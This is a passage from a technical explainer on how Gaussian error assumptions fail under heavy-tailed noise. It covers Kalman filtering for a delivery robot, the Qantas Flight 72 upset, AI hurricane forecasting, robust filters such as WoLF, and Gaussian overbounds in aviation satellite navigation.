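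The planner then uses the wrong estimate and its variance. If it keeps three reported standard deviations away from traffic, the first bad reading reduces its clearance from 3 m to 2.1 m just as the position error rises to 10 m. A limit on collision risk fails in the same way if the planner calculates the risk from that variance.

### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth suddenly pitched nose-down at 37,000 ft. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) traces the accident to false sensor data that the flight control computers accepted as real. The control system was conventional rather than learned, with rules that engineers had written by hand in the early 1990s.

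The false data concerned the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. A wing stalls if this angle is too large, so the computers push the nose down when they receive a high value. Three units supplied the angle to the computers. For most other quantities, the computers used the median of the three values, which a single extreme value cannot move far. For the angle of attack, they used the average of units 1 and 2, because the sensors for units 2 and 3 sat close together on the right of the fuselage. If the aircraft slipped sideways, both could be wrong in the same way, making the median wrong even if the left sensor was correct.

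Because a single wild value can shift an average, the designers added a filter. If unit 1 or 2 differed too much from the median, the computers kept their last good value for 1.2 seconds. If the difference lasted more than one second, they rejected the unit for the rest of the flight. After the 1.2 seconds, they accepted the next average without comparing it with the third unit or limiting how far it could jump. The filter could handle a single spike, a lasting jump or a steady drift, but not a short spike followed by another that was present exactly when the 1.2 seconds ended.

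At 12:40 local time, unit 1 began sending spikes, while the other two units worked normally. Two minutes later, a pair of spikes arrived with the timing that the filter could not handle. The ATSB reports that in the manufacturer's simulation of this moment, unit 2 gave the true angle of 2.3° and unit 1 gave 50.6°. The computers averaged these to about 26°, the same arithmetic as a Kalman update with $K = 1/2$. Two protective functions together moved the elevators 10° in the nose-down direction. For about 1.8 seconds, the pilots' inputs had no effect on the aircraft's pitch.

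The movement threw almost everyone who was not wearing a seat belt up to the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously. At least 60 passengers had been sitting with their seat belts unfastened. The crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia.

Backup computers did not prevent a repeat, because they ran the same algorithm on the same data. After the first pitch-down, an internal check found a disagreement and control passed to other computers. One of them commanded a second, milder pitch-down less than three minutes after the first.

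Peer reviews, a safety assessment and simulations had missed the flaw. It is known to have caused only this one pitch-down in more than 28 million flight hours, and the fault in the sensor unit appeared three times in over 128 million hours of operation. The unit had probably labelled the value of one quantity as another, but investigators could not establish the trigger. A tail model fitted to ordinary angle-of-attack errors would not have predicted the spikes, since they did not come from the sensor's usual noise. Airbus later redesigned the algorithm.

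### Squared error as a Gaussian assumption

A learned model can also contain a Gaussian assumption, even if nobody chose it deliberately. Suppose a neural network predicts a target $y_i$ from inputs $x_i$ with a function $f$, and its errors are independent and Gaussian with constant variance $\sigma^2$. The negative logarithm of the likelihood of $n$ training examples is

$$\frac{n}{2}\ln(2\pi\sigma^2)+\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(y_i-f(x_i)\bigr)^2.$$

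Only the sum depends on $f$, so minimising squared error, a very common way to train models that predict numbers, is maximum-likelihood estimation under this Gaussian model. Each example's influence on the prediction grows in proportion to its error, without limit, as a reading's does in the Kalman filter.

Suppose the network predicts delivery times for one route, where 99 deliveries took 10 minutes and one took 510 because the robot got stuck. If the inputs do not distinguish the deliveries, the prediction with the least squared error is the mean, 15 minutes. That is 5 minutes too long for 99 deliveries and 495 minutes too short for the other, which accounts for 99% of the squared error. If the times follow a power law with a tail index of 2 or less, the expected squared error is infinite for every prediction, so the average loss does not converge as the engineer collects more data.

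Squared error is still useful when the mean is needed. With a finite variance and plenty of data, training on it estimates the mean accurately, even if the noise isn't Gaussian. Training on absolute error instead estimates the median, here 10 minutes, and keeps the stuck delivery from distorting the fit.

A predicted delivery time of 10 or 15 minutes doesn't show that one delivery in 100 takes more than eight hours. If the battery lasts two hours, the planner will send the robot out with either prediction, and about one trip in 100 will end with a flat battery. A robust loss keeps the outlier from distorting the fit, but it also leaves the outlier out of the prediction. To plan for such delays, the robot needs a model that outputs the probabilities of different delivery times.

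### Hurricane forecasts that average away the peak

A single-value forecast can leave out an extreme that is certain to occur. Suppose a hurricane with 100-knot winds is equally likely to be in any of four map squares tomorrow, and winds in the other three will be 20 knots. The mean forecast is 40 knots in every square, even though one of them will have 100-knot winds.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts found a large bias of this kind in its learned model, AIFS. *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) reports that AIFS's single forecasts of maximum wind in 2025 were too low by almost 29 knots on average. For storms that strengthened by at least 30 knots in a day, the error was around 70 knots. The paper attributes this to the model's coarse grid, with squares about 28 km wide, and to training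 that produces only one forecast. A second model, trained to correct AIFS using AIFS's own output, cut the average bias to about 2 knots and the error for rapidly strengthening storms to 23 knots. The original forecasts therefore already contained much of the missing information about storm strength.

Google DeepMind's cyclone model uses a grid of similar size but trains on a different objective. It produces many scenarios and minimises the continuous ranked probability score (Alet, *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, 2026). This score is the average distance between the scenarios and the outcome, minus half the average distance between pairs of scenarios, and lower is better. In the four-square example, forecasting 40 knots for a square in every scenario scores an average of 30. Forecasting 100 knots in a quarter of the scenarios and 20 in the rest scores 15, so this objective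 rewards a forecast that includes the extreme wind speed.

Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that the model's three-day forecasts of 2023 and 2024 storms were on average as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts, for both position and strength. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that up to 6 September 2026 its five-day position errors were as much as 30% below those of the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, though its strength forecasts were only as accurate as the Center's. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) recounts that when Hurricane Isaias approached in October, DeepMind's model correctly indicated the western Florida Panhandle from the start, while conventional models first pointed towards Louisiana.

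DeepMind also raised the number of scenarios per storm from 50 to 1,000. If the model gives an outcome a probability of 1 in 200, a set of 50 scenarios has a 22% chance of including it, while a set of 1,000 has a 99% chance. More scenarios do not help if the model gives the outcome far too low a probability.

Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, compared FGN, a closely related DeepMind model, with the European Centre's physics-based forecasts. FGN forecast the positions of about 90% of 41 storms in 2025 more accurately, but it still tended to underestimate the strongest winds. The researchers suspect a lingering influence from its main training data, ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that includes cyclones but understates their winds.

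### Storms missing from the training data

A harder case is a storm stronger than any in the training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) created this case in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* by training versions of the weather model FourCastNet on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. One version used all the data. For another, they removed every sample with a tropical cyclone of roughly Category 3 or above, about a quarter of the total. For a control version, they removed the same number of samples but kept all the strong storms. They trained each version five times from different random starting points.

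They then tested the versions on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. The full and control versions forecast these storms fairly well, though somewhat too weak. The version trained without strong storms failed consistently. When a forecast began early in a storm's life, the predicted strengthening slowed sharply as the storm neared the highest intensity in the training data. When the storm already exceeded that intensity at the start of a forecast, the model predicted that it would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all of the full and control versions' forecasts reached Category 5 pressure, but none of this version's did, and its output gave no sign that they were unreliable.

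Removing a quarter of the data at random did little harm, which shows that the missing examples caused the failure. All three versions scored similarly on standard tests of global weather, weaker storms and the paths of strong storms, so a developer who looked only at average accuracy would have had no reason to prefer one over another.

Related examples helped if they involved the same physics. When Sun and colleagues removed strong storms from only the western Pacific or only the North Atlantic, the model could still forecast them there with some skill, apparently because of storms in other oceans. Deep low-pressure systems outside the tropics did not help, because they get their energy differently. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reports that, in later work by the same team, adding as few as five simulated extreme events substantially improved a model's forecasts of such events.

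DeepMind's success does not contradict this experiment. Its model trained on records of nearly 5,000 storms, with no strong ones deliberately left out, and even the full version of the older FourCastNet handled Category 5 storms reasonably well. The experiment therefore gives little evidence of how well learned models forecast the kinds of storm in their training data. Good results in recent seasons also do not establish how DeepMind's model would handle a storm well beyond the historical record. Sun and colleagues expect other current models to share the weakness, but they tested only one. They also removed three whole categories, which left a bigger gap than a typical record-breaking storm would.

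### Three causes of failure

Suppose the robot again receives a satellite reading 20 m from its estimate. The error distribution may be heavy-tailed but stable, with reflections producing such readings at about the same rate every month. An engineer can then measure the tail and use an error model that allows for it. More data from the same streets will improve that model.

The receiver may instead have a fault. Faulty readings can differ from the sensor's normal noise in size or timing, so a tail measured on a healthy receiver may not cover them. On Flight 72, the bad unit kept malfunctioning until someone switched it off. The best protection is an independent sensor and a sound way of combining the values. Two of the aircraft's three units were correct throughout, so the median would have stayed at 2.3°.

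The reading may also be right, and the robot may be in a situation absent from its data. If a passer-by has picked it up and carried it 20 m, its wheels have not turned, and its motion model still places it at the kerb. Discarding the reading would be right if it came from a reflection or a fault, but doing so here leaves the robot's position estimate 20 m off. More accurate sensors would not fix the model, just as accurate data on a strong storm did not stop FourCastNet from predicting that the storm would weaken. The engineer has to add examples of the missing situation, simulated if necessary, or make the robot stop when its predictions keep failing.

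One reading is not enough to distinguish these causes, but data from other sensors and the next few seconds often is. If the camera data matches the old position and the satellite readings soon return to normal, the likely cause is a reflection. If the readings stay wrong after the robot reaches open ground, that suggests a receiver fault. If the camera and the receiver both place the robot 20 m from the old position, the motion model is probably wrong.

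## Estimating the state from measurements with outliers

A single reflected signal that placed the robot 20 m from its true position moved the Kalman filter's estimate by 10 m. In a robust estimator, a single extreme observation has only a bounded effect. An engineer can build one by rejecting readings too far from the prediction, giving them less weight, or replacing the Gaussian noise model with a heavier-tailed one.

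Yu, Xiu and Palomar (2025), in *Robust Filtering and Learning in State-Space Models*, compare noise models by their influence functions. If the noise has density $f(v)$, its influence function is the derivative of $\log f(v)$, and the size of that derivative shows how hard an error $v$ pulls on the estimate. For Gaussian noise with variance $R$ the pull is $|v|/R$, which grows without limit. If the tail falls exponentially, the pull levels off at a constant. For a Student-t with $\nu$ degrees of freedom and scale $s$, it is

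$$\frac{(\nu+1)\,|v|}{\nu s^2+v^2},$$

which rises for small errors, peaks, and then falls towards zero. Under this model an extreme reading has almost no effect.

### Rejection, Huber loss and Student-t noise

In the kerb example, with the estimate at 0 and both variances equal to 1, the gap between reading and prediction has a standard deviation of 1.4 m. A common rejection rule discards any reading more than three standard deviations, or 4.2 m, from the prediction. This rule discards the 20 m reading and requires only one comparison. However, a reading at 4.2 m moves the estimate by 2.1 m, while one at 4.3 m does not move it. Wüthrich and colleagues object that there is no rigorous way to choose the threshold, and that the filter loses any information in the discarded readings.

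The Huber loss avoids the sudden jump because it equals the squared error up to a threshold and grows linearly beyond it. A reading's influence on the estimate therefore stops increasing past the threshold but never drops to zero. With a threshold of 1.4 standard deviations, a 3 m reading and a 20 m reading both move the estimate by 1.4 m. The engineer must choose the threshold, and the filter usually must solve a small optimisation problem at each reading.

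With Student-t noise, the filter treats the noise in each reading as Gaussian with its own unknown variance. A large gap between a reading and its predicted value is evidence that the reading had a large variance, so the filter gives it little weight. The engineer has to set the scale and the degrees of freedom, or estimate them from data. The exact posterior distribution of the state is no longer Gaussian, so the filter has to approximate it.

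Wüthrich and colleagues show that an ordinary Gaussian filter can fail even with the correct heavy-tailed noise model, because it uses only the mean and covariance of the sensor model. If 10% of the noise is Cauchy, the variance is infinite and the filter ignores every reading. They instead pass each reading through a function that is nearly linear close to the prediction and flat far from it, then run the usual filter on the result, which adds little computation. The method also tolerated wrong tail settings in a one-dimensional simulation. The true noise had a tail weight of 0.1 and a scale of 10, and versions of this filter that assumed 0.001 and 1, or 0.5 and 100, performed almost as well as one with the correct values.

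### The weighted observation likelihood filter

*Outlier-robust Kalman Filtering through Generalised Bayes* (Duran-Martin, Altamirano and colleagues, 2024) introduces a filter that achieves most of this robustness without iteration. The weighted observation likelihood filter, or WoLF, multiplies the log-likelihood of each reading by a weight $W^2$ between 0 and 1. For Gaussian noise, this is the same as dividing the reading's assumed variance by $W^2$.

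The filter first predicts the state and the reading $\hat y$, exactly as a Kalman filter does. It then computes the weight from the gap,

$$W^2 = \frac{1}{1+(y-\hat y)^2/c^2},$$

where $c$ is a soft threshold that the engineer chooses. The one change to the update is that $R/W^2$ replaces $R$ in the gain:

$$K=\frac{P}{P+R/W^2}.$$

The rest of the update stays the same. For the 20 m reading with $c=2$, the weight is $1/(1+400/4)=1/101$. The assumed variance of the reading rises from 1 to 101, the gain falls to $1/102$, and the estimate moves by 0.2 m instead of 10 m. The reported standard deviation after the update is 0.995 m, compared with 0.71 m for the Kalman filter.

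The influence is bounded because the weight falls faster than the gap grows. At large gaps $W^2$ is close to $c^2/(y-\hat y)^2$, so the gap times the weight shrinks in proportion to $1/|y-\hat y|$. In this example the largest possible move is 0.71 m, from a reading 2.8 m away. Duran-Martin and colleagues prove a more general result about the whole belief, including its variance. They replace one reading with an arbitrary value and measure how far the resulting belief diverges from the original. This divergence has no upper limit for the Kalman filter, but it does for WoLF whenever $W$ is bounded and the product of $W^2$ and the size of the reading is also bounded. A hard cut-off, with weight 1 inside a threshold and 0 outside, meets these conditions too, so rejection is a special case.

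The table compares the methods on the running example. The Student-t row uses 3 degrees of freedom and a scale of 1.15 m.

| Method | Move for a 3 m reading | Move for a 20 m reading | Settings to choose | Computation per reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalman filter | 1.5 m | 10 m | none beyond the noise variances | one update |
| Rejection | 1.5 m | 0 | threshold | at most one update |
| Huber loss | 1.4 m | 1.4 m | threshold | usually several passes |
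| WoLF, $c=2$ | 0.7 m | 0.2 m | soft threshold $c$ | one update |
| Student-t noise | 1.0 m | 0.2 m | scale, degrees of freedom | several passes |

WoLF also discounts good readings. A 1 m reading moves the estimate by 0.44 m, compared with 0.5 m in the Kalman filter, which is optimal if the noise is Gaussian. Raising $c$ to 10 nearly removes this difference, but the 20 m reading then moves the estimate by 3.3 m.

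### How WoLF performed in 2024

Duran-Martin and colleagues simulated an object moving in two dimensions at nearly constant velocity, in 500 trials of 1,000 steps each. In one version, the measurement noise followed a Student-t distribution with 2.01 degrees of freedom, just above the 2 needed for a finite variance. In the other, 5% of measurements were centred on twice the true position, as a software bug might cause. They compared their method with two filters that refine their estimates over several passes. One estimates whether each measurement is an outlier, and the other estimates the noise covariance.

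Under Student-t noise, WoLF tracked the object more closely than the two other robust methods, which did about as well as the ordinary Kalman filter. With corrupted readings, WoLF and the outlier-detecting method tracked it correctly, while the covariance-estimating method and the Kalman filter did not. WoLF ran as fast as the Kalman filter in both versions. The outlier-detecting method took 2.0 times as long in the first version and 3.7 times as long in the second, and the covariance-estimating method took 1.2 and 5.3 times as long.

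These ratios depend partly on tuning. The researchers chose each filter's settings, including the number of passes for the competing filters, to minimise the error on the first trial. This requires the true path, which is not available for a robot in service. The hard cut-off version of WoLF also produced much larger errors in a minority of trials when readings were corrupted.

A second test compared weighted filters with a Huber filter on a simulated atmosphere with 100 variables. The Huber filter was more sensitive to the choice of threshold, because it still updates on a clipped version of each bad reading.

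### Variance-mixture and asymmetric Laplace filters

Walsh's filter, published later in 2024, uses the Student-t model and needs more computation per reading. It estimates the reading's noise variance from the gap, runs a Kalman update with that variance, measures the remaining gap, and repeats. For one sensor and matching settings, the first pass is exactly the WoLF update. Further passes mainly help with moderate readings. In the running example, a 3 m reading moves the estimate by 0.71 m after one pass and 1.0 m after convergence, because the smaller remaining gap suggests less noise. Walsh reports that fewer than ten passes are usually enough. After the last pass, the filter widens its reported uncertainty to account for the unknown noise variance.

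An engineer sets up the filter by stating a maximum expected noise variance and the probability of exceeding it. Walsh tested the filter on three kinds of noise, with 1,000 simulated trials of 600 readings for each. A track counted as lost if, after a settling period, its error exceeded the Kalman filter's worst error at the same moment across all trials. Under Student-t noise with about 2 degrees of freedom, the new filter lost no tracks. Three established robust filters lost 41, 36 and 28 tracks, and their uncertainty estimates were too low.

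This comparison favoured Walsh's filter because the noise matched the filter's model. When 10% of readings were instead spread evenly over a wide range, Walsh's filter lost no tracks, but a filter designed for that kind of outlier had smaller errors. Under purely Gaussian noise, Walsh's filter had clearly larger errors than the Kalman filter, while two of the other filters almost matched the Kalman filter.

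Student-t noise is symmetric, but a blocked satellite signal always makes the measured distance too long. Yu and colleagues therefore use an asymmetric Laplace distribution, whose exponential tails fall at different rates on each side. This distribution is technically light-tailed, so the effect of an extreme reading on the estimate levels off at a constant instead of shrinking toward zero. If the state estimate has variance $P$, a positive outlier can move it by at most $pP/\sigma$ and a negative one by at most $(1-p)P/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ sets the scale and $p$ the asymmetry. With $p=0.2$, a reading that is far too high has a quarter of the effect of one that is far too low. The filter also subtracts an estimated bias that grows with the gap between the reading and its predicted value, and it learns $p$ and $\sigma$ from data.

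In the main test, errors in 80% of readings had a standard deviation of 0.1, while errors in the other 20% had a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of about 0.7. The asymmetric Laplace filter was more accurate than the Huber, Student-t and symmetric Laplace filters. A particle filter, which represents its belief with many random samples, did very well, but its candidate models included the true noise distribution. Average computing times were 0.07 seconds for the Huber filter, 0.70 for the Student-t, 0.78 for the asymmetric Laplace, 2.28 for a skewed Student-t and 47.6 for the particle filter. On daily prices of S&P 500 shares from 2010 to 2023, the asymmetric Laplace filter's volatility estimates had about 30% less error than a Kalman filter's. This error was measured against a slower statistical method's estimates because true volatility can't be observed.

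Work from 2026 mostly extends these approaches. *Bayesian Methods for the Navier-Stokes Equations* (2026) includes a small demonstration of a particle filter that samples the variance of each reading. In the reported run, the error was 0.037, compared with 0.074 for the Kalman filter, and the 90% intervals contained 87% of the true values, up from 76%. *Adaptive Multi-kernel Correntropy Kalman Filter* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses the choice of threshold. Its filter learns how quickly to discount large gaps and gives old evidence less weight over time, so it can adapt if the noise changes. In simulations of target tracking and orientation sensing, it beat a Student-t filter and a version with fixed settings, with no loss of performance under Gaussian noise.

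### When the large reading is true

All these filters identify outliers by their distance from the prediction, so correct readings look like outliers after a passer-by has carried the robot 20 m. *A Robust State Filter Against Unmodeled Process And Measurement Noise* (2025) points out that WoLF then gives these readings low weights, which slows its convergence to the new state.

Suppose the motion model adds a variance of 0.5 between readings, and every reading after the move is exactly 20 m. The Kalman filter comes within 1 m of the new position after 5 readings. WoLF with $c=2$ takes 19, or about two seconds at ten readings a second. A filter that rejects gaps beyond three standard deviations rejects every reading until the 86th, when its growing uncertainty brings a 20 m gap within the threshold. If the threshold depends only on the sensor noise, the filter never recovers while the robot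 stays at the new position.

Rejecting a real outlier can also cause problems. *Outlier detection in state-space models using mean-shift penalisation* (2025) describes a cascade in which the filter skips the state update when it rejects a reading, so the next readings look more surprising and it rejects them too.

The sequence of residuals, the differences between measurements and predictions, helps somewhat to distinguish an outlier from a real change in the state. An isolated outlier produces one large residual, and the next is small again. After a real change, the residuals keep the same sign and shrink only as the estimate catches up. *Optimally (Distributional-)Robust Kalman Filtering* (2010) concludes that a filter can handle both cases only with some delay. *Robust Kalman tracking and smoothing with propagating and non-propagating outliers* (2012) therefore studies a separate filter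 for each case, one that is unaffected by spikes in the measurements and one that follows jumps in the state almost at once, faster than the Kalman filter. An engineer who runs only one of them has to decide in advance whether to expect measurement spikes or state jumps.

The robot can postpone that decision by running two copies of the filter, one for the case where it stayed put and the reading was bad, and one for the case where it was moved. Suppose 5% of readings are bad, the chance that someone moves the robot between two readings is 1 in 10,000, and bad readings and new positions are both equally likely to fall anywhere along a 100 m street. After one reading at 20 m, a bad reading is about 500 times more likely than a move. A second reading at the same place makes the two about equally likely, and a third makes the move about 600 times more likely. The robot could slow down for the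 three tenths of a second these readings take, then commit to the more likely hypothesis.

This calculation assumes that bad readings are independent. Three similar reflections in a row would wrongly favour the move. *Doubly Outlier-Robust Online Infinite Hidden Markov Model* (2026) proves that, in systems that switch between regimes, outliers can still distort the belief about which regime the system is in, even if WoLF protects the estimate within each regime.

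A second sensor helps if it does not share the first one's faults. *Robust and Trend Following Student's t Kalman Smoothers* (2013) simulated a sudden change of state with one reliable sensor and one prone to outliers. A smoother, which also uses later readings to estimate earlier states, ignored the outliers but followed the change poorly when it assumed Student-t errors for both sensors and for the motion. Using a Gaussian error model for the reliable sensor let it follow the change while still ignoring the outliers, because a large gap between that sensor's reading and the estimate then had a strong effect on the estimate. The delivery robot could use a Gaussian error model for its camera on a street with distinctive buildings, but not where two corners look alike.

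### Unknown noise, several sensors and several peaks

Duran-Martin and colleagues list outliers in the dynamics, such as the carried robot, among WoLF's limitations. They also assume the engineer knows the normal covariance of the sensor noise and of the motion. If rain triples the satellite receiver's ordinary error from 1 m to 3 m, a filter with $c=2$ gives a typical reading a weight of only 0.3. The filter may still work, but its reported uncertainty no longer has a sound basis.

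A single weight for all sensors wastes information when only one has failed. Chughtai, Tahir and Uppal (2023) point out in *EMORF/S* that exact inference with a separate outlier indicator for each of $m$ measurements needs $2^m$ Kalman filters per update, or 1,024 for ten measurements. Their method instead alternates between estimating the state and deciding which measurements are bad, and it allows for correlated noise among the good ones. *NIR-EKF* (2026) also models outliers separately in each measurement, and describes how earlier methods still trade off computation against the risk of discarding valid data.

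WoLF's last listed limitation is that its belief has a single peak. If the robot could be at either of two similar corners 40 m apart, a Gaussian belief centred between them is 20 m off in both cases, and reweighting the readings can't fix that. Straka and Hanebeck (2026), in *Fixed-structure Gaussian Mixture Filtering with Robust Measurement Updates under Outliers*, represent the belief as a sum of several Gaussians and update each one with a Student-t noise model. This filter can treat both corners as possible until a reading distinguishes them, but it needs a robust update for every Gaussian in the sum. They tested it on a simulated target in two dimensions, with outliers in the measured direction.

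## Covering a heavy tail with a wider Gaussian

A robust estimator limits how far an outlier can move the position estimate, but an aircraft descending through cloud also needs a bound on the remaining error. Aviation satellite navigation relies on a Gaussian overbound, a Gaussian made wide enough that its tail probabilities are at least as large as those of the real error. One reason, as Li and colleagues explain in their work on the Cauchy-Gaussian overbound, is that the systems that send corrections to aircraft have little bandwidth, and a Gaussian can be described with only one or two numbers.

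### Protection levels and alert limits

The receiver turns these bounds into a protection level, a distance that the position error should exceed with no more than a set probability, called the integrity risk. Suppose a 1 m error in the range to satellite $i$ shifts the computed height by $s_i$ metres, and the bound on that range error is a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma_i$. The vertical protection level is then

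$$\text{VPL} = K\sqrt{\sum_i s_i^2\sigma_i^2},$$

where $K$ is 5.33 for a risk of 1 in 10 million. The alert limit is the largest error the operation can tolerate. If the protection level exceeds the alert limit, the aircraft may not use the service for that operation, however small the actual error is.

*Jackknife ARAIM* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses a vertical alert limit of 35 m for approaches with a decision height of 200 feet. If the square root in the formula comes to 5 m, the protection level is 27 m and the approach can go ahead. If it comes to 7 m, the protection level is 37 m, which is over the limit, and the pilot needs another landing aid or another airport. The real height error might be 2 m in both cases, so a conservative bound can rule out an approach even when the error is well within the limit.

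### Single, paired and two-step bounds

Let $F(x)$ be the probability that the real error is at most $x$, and $F_{ob}(x)$ the same probability under the bound. The basic condition, which DeCleene introduced in 2000, is

$$F_{ob}(x)\ge F(x)\ \text{ where } F(x)\le \tfrac12, \qquad F_{ob}(x)\le F(x)\ \text{ where } F(x)>\tfrac12.$$

The single Gaussian overbound is the narrowest zero-mean Gaussian that bounds the real error in both tails. For every distance from zero, it must have at least as much probability beyond that distance on each side as the real error does.

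The height error is a weighted sum of the errors from all the satellites in view, and whoever broadcasts the bounds doesn't know which satellites a given aircraft will use. Bounds on the individual errors must therefore also guarantee a bound on their sum, which the condition above doesn't ensure. Suppose an error is equally likely to be −3, −1, 1 or 3 m, and the proposed bound is equally likely to be −3, −2, 2 or 3 m. The bound covers each error. But two independent errors add up to 2 m or more in 6 of 16 cases, while two independent draws from the bound do so in only 4, because 3 − 1 is 2 but 3 − 2 is only 1. DeCleene proved that the bounds also hold for sums if the errors are independent and each error and its bound have symmetric distributions with a single peak.

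Real satellite errors rarely meet that requirement. The paired overbound drops it by using two Gaussians with the same standard deviation, one shifted left and one shifted right. The left one must have $F_L(x)\ge F(x)$ at every $x$, and the right one must have $F_R(x)\le F(x)$. The drawback is that the right-hand Gaussian needs a light left tail and a heavy right tail, and a symmetric curve can meet both conditions only if it is shifted. In one of Li and colleagues' simulated examples, the average error was 0.02 m, but the best pair of Gaussians had to be centered 10.55 m either side of zero.

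The two-step overbound reduces this shift. It first bounds each side with a symmetric, single-peaked curve of flexible shape, then finds the narrowest Gaussian that bounds the outer half of that curve. Only two numbers still need to be broadcast, a shift and a standard deviation.

### What the extra width costs

Suppose 95% of range errors come from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 m and 5% from one with a standard deviation of 5 m. The variance is $0.95\times1+0.05\times25=2.2$, so the overall standard deviation is about 1.5 m. A Gaussian overbound needs a standard deviation of 5 m, because the tail of any narrower Gaussian eventually drops below that of the wide component, even though the wide component produces only 5% of the errors.

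| Error exceeded with probability | Real errors | Gaussian with the same variance | Gaussian overbound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.3 m | 2.9 m | 9.8 m |
| 1 in 10 million | 23.8 m | 7.9 m | 26.6 m |

The Gaussian with the same variance is dangerous because it predicts errors above 7.9 m only once in 10 million readings, while real errors exceed that distance about once in 175. The overbound is safe. It is only 12% too wide at the extreme but more than four times too wide at the 95% level, so the excess width mainly affects ordinary operation.

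Because the overbound fits ordinary errors loosely, it also overstates extreme risks when errors from several satellites are added. The sum of eight such errors exceeds about 40 m once in 10 million times, but the overbound puts that threshold at 75 m. It treats all eight satellites as always being in their bad state, when usually at most one is.

An overbound exists here because the mixture is technically light-tailed. No Gaussian bounds a true power law at every distance, since $e^{-x^2/2\sigma^2}$ eventually falls below $x^{-a}$ for any $\sigma$ and $a$. For the earlier Student-t errors (3 degrees of freedom, variance 1), a Gaussian with standard deviation 5 is a valid bound only out to an error of about 20. Covering these errors down to a risk of 1 in 10 million takes a standard deviation of 30, and 1 in a billion takes 123. An engineer therefore has to choose where the bound stops, either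 at the required risk or at a physical limit on the error. Navigation engineers also leave hardware failures out of the overbound and handle them with separate fault detection.

### A Cauchy core with Gaussian tails

Li and colleagues designed a bound that fits ordinary errors more closely. It uses a Cauchy distribution in the centre and a Gaussian in the tails. Although the Cauchy is heavy-tailed, with a small scale it has a sharp peak like that of the real errors, and its tails become far too heavy only a long way from the centre. The wide Gaussian fits well in the tails but badly near the centre.

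For symmetric errors, the method finds the narrowest Cauchy distribution and the narrowest Gaussian that each satisfy the overbound condition, then uses whichever is tighter at each error size. Switching abruptly between them would make the density jump upwards, so the bound would no longer have a single peak and might not hold when errors are added together. The method therefore joins the two cumulative distribution curves with a straight line tangent to both. Li and colleagues tried this on a mixture of 90% Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 1 m and 10% with a standard deviation of 10 m. The bound followed a Cauchy distribution of scale 0.83 m out to 12.8 m, and a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 8.72 m beyond 22.6 m.

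The method uses a pair of bounds for asymmetric errors. In the simulated example, a pure Cauchy pair needed a shift of 23.9 m because the right-hand bound also had a long left tail. Replacing that tail with a Gaussian one cut the shift to 0.04 m. In the far tails, the method switches to a pair of Gaussians.

The first test added the symmetric mixture errors to simulated GPS and Galileo signals over 24 hours. At an integrity risk of 1 in a billion, the average vertical protection level was 15% lower than with the single Gaussian overbound, and the reduction ranged from 7% to 26%. The two bounds are identical beyond 22.6 m, so the entire reduction came from fitting smaller errors better.

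The second test used an hour of real data from Hong Kong, with 4,562 errors from satellites low enough in the sky for reflections to affect their signals. The average protection level was 21% lower than with NavDEN, an earlier non-Gaussian bound made of discrete steps, and 47% lower than with the two-step Gaussian. The two-step Gaussian had a shift of 4.5 m, although the average error was only 2 cm. All three protection levels stayed above the actual height error, which never exceeded 2.89 m.

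An hour without a violation is almost no evidence about a risk of 1 in a billion, and the far tail of the bound is extrapolated from a few thousand errors. In the simulated example, bounding the mixture at every distance takes a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 10 m. The fitted Gaussian, at 8.72 m, is too narrow beyond about 37 m, probably because the fit covered a finite range of errors. The comparison with the single Gaussian is still fair because both bounds share this tail. Li and colleagues also assume that errors from different satellites are independent, but one large building could make them correlated.

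The method helps most when bad readings are rare but very bad. In further simulations, its advantage over the two-step Gaussian grew from 6.5% to 24% as the share of errors from the narrow component rose from 60% to 95%. However, the bound needs more than three parameters, which is awkward for low-bandwidth broadcast channels, and the receiver has to add the errors numerically instead of summing variances.

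### Non-Gaussian bounds in fault detection

The principal Gaussian overbound, from 2024, relies more on Gaussian methods. It fits a mixture of two Gaussians to the errors, then widens and shifts each component until the mixture is a valid bound. It assumes the errors have a mean of zero, but real errors often don't.

Bounds of this kind are also used to detect faults. A test for a faulty satellite raises an alarm when a range looks too far off to be ordinary error, so an inflated Gaussian raises the alarm threshold. In the 95/5 example, a test on a single error with a 5% false-alarm rate would use a threshold of 2.3 m with the true distribution and 9.8 m with the overbound, so the test using the overbound would miss a 6 m fault.

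Yan, Song and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient Detector for Faulty GNSS Measurements Detection With Non-Gaussian Noises*, developed a test that works with any error distribution that has a density. It leaves out one satellite, computes the position from the rest, predicts the range to the omitted satellite, and compares the prediction with the measurement. The difference is a weighted sum of the individual errors, so the software can calculate its distribution from their bounds. The standard method, solution separation, compares the positions computed with and without the satellite. The paper proves that the two tests are equivalent, but solution separation calculates distributions for three coordinates and the receiver's clock, so the new test needs about a quarter of the computation. The new test handles only one fault at a time and assumes zero-mean errors.

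*Jackknife ARAIM* extends the test to several simultaneous faults. In worldwide simulations with error models based on real data, Yan and colleagues compared it with methods that use Gaussian bounds. With GPS alone, its vertical protection level at the 99.5th percentile was below 45 m, compared with 50 m for the Gaussian method. Adding Galileo's satellites raised the Gaussian protection levels above 60 m, when extra satellites should have helped, because Galileo's errors had heavier tails and the Gaussian used to cover them was overly wide. With non-Gaussian bounds, the protection levels stayed below 40 m, and the system met the 35 m alert limit in normal operation more than 92% of the time.

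### When more uncertainty lowers the computed risk

In all these cases the danger lies outside a limit, so widening the Gaussian can only raise the computed risk. But widening can lower the computed risk when the danger lies in a small region. Satellite operators face this problem with conjunctions, which are predicted close passes between two objects in orbit.

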